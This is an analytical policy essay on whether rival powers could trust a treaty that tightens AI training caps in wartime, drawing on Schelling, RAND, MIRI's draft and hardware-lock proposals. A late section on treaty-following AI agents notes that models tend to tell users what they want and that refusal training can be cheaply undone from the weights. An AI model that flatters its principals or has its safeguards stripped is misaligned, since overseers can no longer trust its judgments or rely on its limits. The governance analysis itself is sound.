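Governments have rushed to act before a limit took effect. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October, and in the seven weeks before that date the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada. Russia sent its landing ships through the Turkish straits about two weeks before it invaded Ukraine. In both cases the government knew roughly when the limit would begin. A wartime cap on AI would tend to favour whichever side meant to start the war, because that side could finish its training runs before choosing when to attack, while a state that feared an attack could only guess when the cap would begin.

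The peacetime cap would limit the rush somewhat, because a government that obeyed it could only do more runs of the permitted size. A treaty that capped runs only in wartime would not limit the rush at all.

### Striking before a breakout

A power that expects its rival to ignore the wartime cap might bomb the rival's data centres before the rival could pull ahead. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects its position to worsen later, rather than a preemptive attack, which it makes because it believes the other side is about to strike.

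Powell describes the preventive motive, in which a declining state fights because it cannot trust a rising one. The preemptive motive can arise even when both sides would prefer peace. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to.

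Schelling turned this reciprocal fear of surprise attack into a simple model. Peace is worth 1 to each side. Attacking an unprepared enemy is worth h, and suffering such an attack costs h. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also has some probability P of attacking when it would do better not to, because of irrationality or a mistake. A side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h, and a side that holds back can expect (1 − P) − Ph. Holding back is better as long as

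P < 1 − h.

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack without good reason. If it is worth 90% as much, each can tolerate only a 10% chance.

Schelling wanted to know whether fear would compound, with each side growing more likely to attack because the other was afraid. In this version it does not. When both sides know the probabilities, either the risk is already high enough to make one of them attack, in which case both do, or their fear of each other's fear does not make an attack more likely.

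The spiral appears once both sides rely on imperfect warnings. A warning system can miss an attacking plane by taking it for a seagull, or raise a false alarm over a real seagull. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence of an attack. That makes a false alarm more likely, which gives its enemy reason to accept weaker evidence too.

Evidence of an AI breakout, such as chips leaving a data centre, would probably be at least this ambiguous. As war came closer, each government would have reason to act on thinner evidence, just as the inspectors who might have corrected a mistake were leaving.

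Schelling's model also suggests that making surprise attacks less likely to succeed would reduce the danger. If a surprise attack succeeds with probability Q, each side can tolerate a risk of up to 1 − Qh. With h at 0.9, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the tolerable risk from 10% to 55%. Both sides benefit, including the one whose attack has become less likely to work, so a state may gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying for a better alarm system for its enemy.

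For AI, the equivalent would be data centres that are hard to destroy in one blow. The MIRI draft would instead have every member gather its chips into monitored clusters, as MIRI explains in its defence of the plan. That would help inspectors, but it would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit. Schelling noticed a related problem with missiles. Low limits could leave each side with too few missiles to retaliate after a first strike.

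### How often states have struck first

Preemptive wars are very rare. According to the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter, in his 1995 article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth", counted only three in the twentieth century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six Day War of 1967.

Preventive wars seem to be much more common than preemptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a study of 79 major wars between states since Napoleon's time, classes 29% of them as preemptive or preventive. The figure could be from 19% to 33%, depending on how one defines the categories, and it is higher for the wars since 1945. If Reiter is right about preemption, most of these wars must have been preventive. But "preventive" is a broad label, since, as the Carnegie Council points out, most countries that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing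 something worse.

Strong states have also passed up chances for preventive war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study that the Pentagon has released, attributes this mostly to America's moral aversion to starting wars. The prospect of fighting the Soviet army across Europe would also explain much of the restraint. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

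The states that did suffer preventive strikes on their nuclear sites were weaker. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel called the danger imminent, but both governments wanted to stop Iran from building a weapon it did not yet have.

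Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors were working in the country when the bombing started. The day before, the governing board of their agency had declared Iran in breach of its obligations. A ceasefire came within two weeks, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war again. The strikes destroyed equipment and probably delayed the programme, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about it.

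Researchers at RAND, an American organisation that studies security policy, have asked how far this history applies to AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that there is a low absolute probability of a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later RAND version, reaches the same conclusion.

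According to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2025), the RAND analysis is based on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. To attack, leaders would have to believe both that AGI would put them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and that force could prevent this without setting off a general war. It is hard to see American or Chinese leaders being confident that they could use force without a general war while both countries have nuclear weapons.

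But a wartime cap matters most when war already looks likely, which is when the RAND estimate may be least reassuring. A government that expects to be fighting its rival within weeks has less reason to worry that bombing data centres would start a war. Iran, Ukraine and Russia all attacked data centres in 2026 during wars already under way.

### Starting a conflict to keep a lead

The leading power might also use the cap to protect its lead. If it feared that its rival would soon catch up, it could provoke a clash, announce that war had broken out and demand that both sides cut their training runs to a tenth. It would still have the better models, and the rival could no longer do the training needed to surpass them.

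Burdette and Demelash give some reason to worry that the leader would attack. They think a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one. But the monopolist in their case relies on force alone, whereas under a wartime cap the leader would need the rival to obey the treaty during a conflict the leader had started.

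Suppose that freezing the lead is worth 12 units to the leader if the rival complies and nothing if it does not. A border clash that does the leader 5 units of harm would be worth starting if the rival were more than about 42% likely to comply. A full-scale war that does 100 units of harm would never be worth starting, even if the rival were certain to comply. Historical cases of a state starting a war to bring a treaty clause into force are hard to find, probably because war does so much harm to the state that starts it. The danger comes from a treaty that lets a government lower the cap with little fighting.

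Much therefore depends on what counts as war. If the treaty required a formal declaration, a leader could lower the cap by declaring war, even without any fighting. But two states could fight a large war under the peacetime cap by never declaring it; the United States has not formally declared war since 1942.

A treaty that counted any deadly clash as war would have the opposite weakness. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in the Himalayas, and at least 24 died, but neither government called it a war. Under such a treaty, those few hours of fighting could have changed what AI developers in both countries were allowed to train, and a leader who wanted that change could arrange another clash.

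Raising the threshold for what counts as war, for example to a certain number of deaths or days of fighting, would make it harder to stage a conflict. But both sides could then rush during the opening days of a real war, before the limits tightened. Turkey ruled on whether a war had begun when it applied the rules for its straits, though no neutral country could do the same for AI limits.

The treaty would have to define the end of the war as carefully as its start. If the cap stays low until the fighting stops, a leading state that likes the freeze has a reason to keep a minor conflict going.

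### Attacking to enforce the agreement

Some proposed treaties would deliberately permit attacks. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules, or intends to do so imminently. The target need not have joined the treaty. The permitted actions include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force.

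The draft treats these actions as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government, and it must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action or treat it as provocation or aggression.

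That promise would be among the hardest in the agreement to keep. A government whose data centres had just burned down would have to accept the attacker's judgment that the evidence was good and the force was proportionate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the dispute were between its two founding members, the attacker would help judge its own case.

If Article XII were combined with a wartime cap, a strike to enforce the peacetime rules could itself count as the outbreak of war. That would cut both sides' cap to a tenth when they trusted each other least. Once at war, either side could also describe an ordinary air raid on a data centre as a protective action.

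MIRI concedes that enforcement might fail. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line". Other states would probably try to sabotage its project, but those with their own chips might abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubted that sabotage would work. MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, though what happened after June 2025 makes that precedent discouraging.

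Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would act to disable the project, with or without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. If every government expects this, none should try to gain dominance this way, and nobody needs to attack.

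They have little faith in a voluntary pause, because armies want the abilities it would forbid. They argue that states would break such a treaty without the threat of force. On this view, the threat of sabotage would help keep an AI limit in place and give governments a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that a data centre was only running consumer services and was not worth attacking.

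Mazarr rejects most of this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND analysis. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja had already published a response to earlier critics, but it did not persuade him. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a state that thought it could finish before being attacked would have reason to hurry.

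Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex slightly weaken the first of these objections, but one company's sites within reach of a neighbour are much easier to hit than the whole AI industry of a distant great power. The objection about intelligence seems stronger. A treaty would at least supply the missing threshold, because any training run above the cap would break it. In the running example, though, the wartime threshold is 10²³ FLOP, and a run of that size is far too small to justify a war on its own.

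Covert sabotage looks less dangerous than bombing, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that it is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong anyway. But in a crisis, a government whose training run had failed for ordinary reasons might then suspect an attack, much as an oversensitive warning system can register a seagull as a plane.

The two camps also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, so that the threat of sabotage stays believable, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The RAND report that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make a preventive attack less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise hope to deter conflict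 by making the AI industry more resilient. For rivals close to war, hardening seems the safer choice, because it gives each government less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But dispersed sites are harder to inspect.

### When a limit would make an attack less likely

These dangers need to be compared with the dangers of having no limit. Without one, each power would expect the other to train the most capable models it could before and during a war. A state that thought its enemy's next model would decide the war would have a strong reason to attack before that model was ready. If it believed the enemy would keep to a limit, it would no longer have that reason to attack the enemy's data centres, and it would have less need to rush its own models into use.

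This benefit could be large, because fear of a rival's future strength has apparently contributed to many more wars than fear of an imminent strike. It would also serve each state's own security. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of his 1960 essay, Schelling argues that a government can cooperate with a potential enemy against surprise attack without giving up a national military policy, and may improve its own military position by doing so.

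A simple calculation shows when a limit would help. Suppose a state would lose 20 by attacking its rival's data centres, and the attack would certainly prevent a breakout. If the state waits, its expected loss is the chance that the rival tries to break out, times the chance that the state could not respond in time, times the loss from a successful breakout. The state should attack if this expected loss is above 20. All the numbers in the table are invented.

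| Case | Chance that the rival tries to break out | Chance of responding in time | Loss from a successful breakout | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 40% | 100 | 30 |
| Limit that the state believes | 20% | 20% | 100 | 16 |
| Limit that the state doubts | 40% | 20% | 100 | 32 |
| Doubted limit, longer response window | 40% | 60% | 100 | 16 |
| Doubted limit, smaller lead | 40% | 20% | 50 | 16 |

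A state that complies with the limit has stopped its large training runs and would have to restart them, so it is less likely to respond to a rival's breakout in time. If it believes the rival will comply, the lower risk of a breakout makes up for this, and it has no reason to attack. If it has serious doubts, it is slightly more tempted to attack than it would be with no limit, even though the limit has made a breakout less likely.

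Even if states believed in the limit, some dangers would remain. Their belief would make a frozen lead more valuable, which would strengthen the motives to rush before the war or stage a conflict. Those motives seem easier to manage, because the peacetime cap restrains the rush and a staged conflict can easily grow into a war whose harm outweighs the value of the lead.

The size of the lead matters because a state would not need to bomb a data centre to stop a rival from gaining a small advantage. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and a government that expected a sudden leap might attack even if none was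 coming.

Exercises at RAND offer a little evidence about how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left to act.

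Under a wartime cap, a government that expected to discover an illegal training run eight months before the run could affect the war could ask for an explanation, look for better evidence and restart its own programme. A government that expected only two weeks' warning would have to decide whether to attack before it knew whether its rival had cheated.

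## What would make the promise easier to believe?

A good design for a wartime AI cap would change what a government wants to do, or can do, once war has begun. It must also keep working during the fighting, and it should not deter the states that matter from signing. It need not be perfect, since in the earlier signing example, a government facing a 10% risk of war needed to see only a 44% chance that its rival would comply.

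Patell and Guest offer a useful way to sort the options, though they consider a one-sided promise, an American pledge not to use a decisive lead in AI against rivals. They borrow the political scientist Kai Quek's four ways of making a promise costly.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
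| Sunk cost | Now | It pays anyway | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | It pays anyway | Maintaining a base in a foreign country |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the cost back | A deposit that it forfeits by breaking its promise |

Sunk and installment costs do not deter a breach, because the state bears them whether or not it breaches. They could still be evidence of sincerity if only a sincere government would accept them. In Patell and Guest's model, however, an aggressive government is at least as willing to accept them. Both kinds of government want to avoid an attack while they build their lead, and the aggressive one also hopes to exploit that lead later.

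Tying hands and reducible costs can make the promise believable if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A government that would gain V by exploiting its lead will keep its promise only if the penalty is at least V. Sincere and aggressive governments then behave alike, so rivals can believe the promise even if they never learn which kind they are facing.

Patell and Guest add a fifth option, the foreclosure guarantee, which makes the forbidden act very difficult or impossible.

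The two problems described earlier, that a state's power may grow and its intentions may change, limit all of these except a complete guarantee. Suppose a rival would lose 20 by attacking now and 100 if the leading state later turned on it. Even if the leader is sincere today, the rival should wait only if it thinks the chance of the leader's intentions changing is 20% or less.

A mutual cap is easier to enforce in one respect than a promise from a state with a decisive lead. That state might be too strong for anyone to punish, while two powers that enter a war with similar AI can still hurt each other. But in Patell and Guest's model, only an aggressive government gains by breaking its promise, whereas under a wartime cap, a government with no wish to dominate anyone might also cheat because it feared that its enemy was about to.

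A breach of a cap is also harder to detect than an attack on a rival. If a breach is worth 3 more than compliance and has only a one in four chance of being detected and punished, the penalty must exceed 12 to deter it. Patell and Guest leave mutual versions of their ideas to future research.

### Forbidding withdrawal during a war

A ban on withdrawal binds a state only weakly. It makes breaking the cap more embarrassing, but the government is as able and as tempted to break it as before. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The landmine convention also suggests that threatened states may leave before such a ban applies to them.

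Under the ban, a government could no longer give notice of withdrawal and then claim that its large training runs were lawful. Every run above the cap would be a breach, which could matter if allies or chip suppliers had agreed to respond to breaches.

Domestic law could give the ban more force, for example by requiring a vote of the legislature before the army exceeded the cap. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening Congress's control over the use of force. But the American record is discouraging. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A secret training programme would be even easier to shield from scrutiny, because under the strictest secrecy rules the Pentagon can inform only a few committee leaders in Congress and their senior staff.

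The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up its AI hardware. That would work if the state cooperated, but a government leaving during a war presumably wouldn't. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state is hard to stop, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

A ban on withdrawal would drive fewer states away if the wartime limit were milder. In the earlier landmine example, a government should leave early once it puts the chance of war above 5%. If a milder limit cut the government's wartime loss from 20 to 5, the government could stay until it put that chance above 20%.

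### A milder limit

States might keep a mild wartime cap even if they would break a strict one, because a stricter limit makes cheating more rewarding. In the running example, the two powers could halve the cap in wartime instead of cutting it to a tenth, or leave the peacetime cap unchanged.

A milder cap would also need less inspection. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could reach the strict wartime cap in under five months, but would need about two years to reach a halved cap, which is longer than most of the wars in Morrow's data. The two powers could therefore keep the current limit on unmonitored clusters and would not have to open many smaller sites to inspectors during the fighting.

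However, a milder cap prevents less of the wartime rush. An army could still hurry out a model half the size of the peacetime limit and skip the safety tests. If haste is more dangerous than size, the treaty could replace the extra cut with required tests before deployment, but an enemy would find the tests much harder to verify.

Governments could instead agree to a single low cap for both peace and war, roughly as the MIRI draft proposes. Because the cap would not change when war broke out, they would have no reason to rush training beforehand or to stage a conflict to trigger a stricter limit. They would still be tempted to cheat in wartime, and the low cap would restrict their AI training throughout peacetime as well. Only governments that feared AI itself would be likely to accept such a cap.

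In *Part III* of their study of AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a related rule that they call a ratchet. After a major accident, for example, states might ban nearly all large computing jobs and then permit particular kinds as they came to understand them. The rules could only loosen, which should make signing easier, but the treaty could not respond to a new danger. More efficient training methods might also make runs below the original threshold dangerous.

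### Tightening in steps before a war

The cap could also fall in stages as a crisis deepened. Inspectors would probably still be working during the early stages, and each step would expose a complying state to less risk than a single large cut would. Suppose a state would lose 20 by obeying the full wartime cap while its enemy cheated. With four equal steps and an inspection after each, it would lose about 5 if its enemy cheated at the first step.

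Like sunk costs, an enemy's compliance with the early steps would be weak evidence of what it would do in a war, because a government planning to cheat should comply until its rival has given up as much as possible. The steps would therefore protect a state only against a cheat too impatient to wait. They could also hasten the rush to train new models, since both sides would know after the first step that more were coming.

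Somebody would also have to decide when the crisis was serious enough for the next step. Permits that expire would avoid that decision. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only under rules signed by all the main members, each set lasting perhaps three months. A treaty could likewise require both powers to renew permission for large training runs every three months. If either stopped signing, the cap would tighten without anyone declaring a crisis.

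But a state could then withhold its signature to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could do so to shut down everyone else's. They suggest letting a majority of members, or even a single one, extend the old rules. This doesn't solve the problem when there are only two members, because either power can keep the looser cap in place if one signature is enough, and either can impose the stricter one if both are needed.

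The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for automatic penalties, had a similar mechanism. Once a participant reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The UN treated the sanctions as back in force the next month, but Russia and China rejected the move. The automatic rule stopped them from vetoing the sanctions but could not make them comply.

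### A deposit in a neutral country

Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is a deposit, or escrow. They suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Under a mutual wartime cap, both powers would place chips abroad on these terms.

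The host would have to be neutral, because a deposit deters cheating only if the owner can keep it safe by complying. An enemy would probably seize any chips on its territory as soon as war began, so the owner would have nothing to lose by cheating. The owner would also have nothing to lose if it expected someone to bomb the chips. Drones damaged data centres in two Gulf states in 2026, so a country near the fighting would be a poor host.

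Choosing the size of the deposit is hard. Patell and Guest worry that an amount large enough to deter an aggressive state would be politically impossible. The deposit would also shrink relative to a country's total computing power. If that total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a deposit equal to a fifth of it would equal a twentieth after a year. States could keep adding chips, or deposit something that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, though a government close to losing a war would probably sacrifice the artefacts.

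A wartime cap makes it easier to decide when to return the deposit. If the United States got its chips back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to turn on its rivals. Under the cap, the host could hold the chips until the war ended. But the owner might lose its connection to them during the fighting, so it would want to keep its most important computing at home.

A powerful owner might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest point out that if the host could destroy the chips quickly, the owner would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time, which is harder. The host would still need the courage to punish a great power at war, perhaps on disputed evidence of a hidden training run. Closing its straits was easier for Turkey, because it could see the ships and had its own reasons to apply the rule.

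A neutral body's role could instead be limited to inspecting sites and deciding when a war had begun. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be a poor model, because it must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. In a war between them, that information would help each side choose targets in the other. A wartime body would have to keep the details secret and report only whether each site had passed.

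This would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between checking on an enemy and spying on it. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors with military secrets and accept their verdict without seeing the evidence. The MIRI draft would also allow either founding member to veto a surprise inspection of its own suspected sites. A wartime treaty would have to remove that veto, which might discourage both members from signing.

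### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Part of the promise could be built into AI itself. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) that would obey their government except where an order would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the treaty's relevant provisions, interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi call this a self-executing commitment because officials would not have to choose to comply each time.

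Building the limits into the AI systems themselves would help most with rules that many people can break. If a targeting system refused to select a target without human approval, an impatient drone crew could not ignore the rule so easily, and the enemy would see fewer violations that it might mistake for government policy. AI agents doing research on AI could also refuse to work on forbidden training methods.

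Agents without such limits could make cheating easier. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect these agents to carry out illegal orders that human staff might refuse, and to be less likely than staff to alert the press. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. The MIRI draft relies on whistleblowers to expose secret training runs, so replacing staff with obedient agents would weaken one of its main checks.

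Some evidence suggests that AI can interpret treaties well enough. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and judges gave them average to superior scores. But a good answer does not show that a model reasoned properly. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying unwritten international law but then fail to use it. Models also tend to give users the answers they want, so each government's AI agents might interpret an unclear clause in that government's favour.

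The larger problem in war is that a government could switch the restriction off. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests. A government that held the weights of its own agents could do this in secret, and would probably use far too little computing power to reach either the peacetime or the wartime cap. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how a treaty for such agents should handle withdrawal and the suspension of its rules.

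If the enemy controlled the switch, it would have power over the other side's army. A neutral country could hold the weights and run the agents remotely, but few governments would depend on a foreign data centre to defend themselves.

The government might not even need to alter the agents. If the treaty allowed a state to stop complying once its enemy had cheated, the agents would have to judge whether that had happened, mostly from information their own government gave them. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in weapons built to fire only after an enemy attack, since the operator could trick the weapon into detecting one. Removing the exception would prevent the trick, but an honest state's agents would then keep obeying a cap that its enemy had abandoned.

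Treaty-following agents therefore seem more useful against unauthorised breaches than against a government that has decided to cheat. They might slow such a government down a little, because it would have to order engineers to remove the restriction, and one of them might disclose the order.

### Locks on the chips, or inspection alone

Hardware controls are meant to make a government unable to train a model above the cap, so that other states need not rely on its promise. Scher and colleagues mention off-switches that the United States and China could install in each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Reliable controls would hold however much a government stood to gain by breaking the cap and whoever was in charge, so they would solve the problems of both changing power and changing intentions. But they would have to withstand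 a government that had seized the machines and put its best engineers to work on them. Mutual off-switches would also be dangerous in a war, because each side would have a strong reason to shut down the other's data centres immediately, even if the other was complying. Expecting this, governments might refuse to sign or secretly prepare to disable the switches.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based on verification alone may be more stable than one that relies on locked chips. If one side found a way around the locks, it could race ahead while the other was still trying to unlock its own chips. A single software flaw might let the cheating side unlock a huge number of chips at once. If the agreement only monitored chips, the other side could start racing as soon as it discovered the breach.

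In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning a race is worth U. Losing the race is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which happens in a race with probability D. If the first side to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability P, the agreement is stable when

U(1 − D)P < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U of 1.5 and a D of 10%, so the agreement is stable as long as P is below 74%. With rapid detection, P should be close to 50%, because the victim would begin racing almost as soon as the cheat did. A cheat that had secretly defeated the locks might have a much better chance.

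War would presumably make winning the race more valuable. If U rose to 2, P would have to be below 56% for the agreement to hold. If U rose to 3, P would have to be below 37%, so the agreement would fail even if the victim responded instantly. With U at 3, the agreement could hold only if both sides put the risk of catastrophe above one in three.

The case for verification alone also depends on detecting a breach quickly. If inspectors left when war began, a state that cheated could gain a longer head start, and locked chips might be the better choice. But Aarne and Petrie expect that even locked chips would need some inspections to detect tampering, so the locks would also become less trustworthy after inspectors left.

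They allow one exception in favour of locks, when a breach could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage before the other side could respond. A cheating state could have months to do this without monitoring, but might have only hours if monitoring were nearly continuous. In 2025 they did not find it plausible that a breach could do either within hours.
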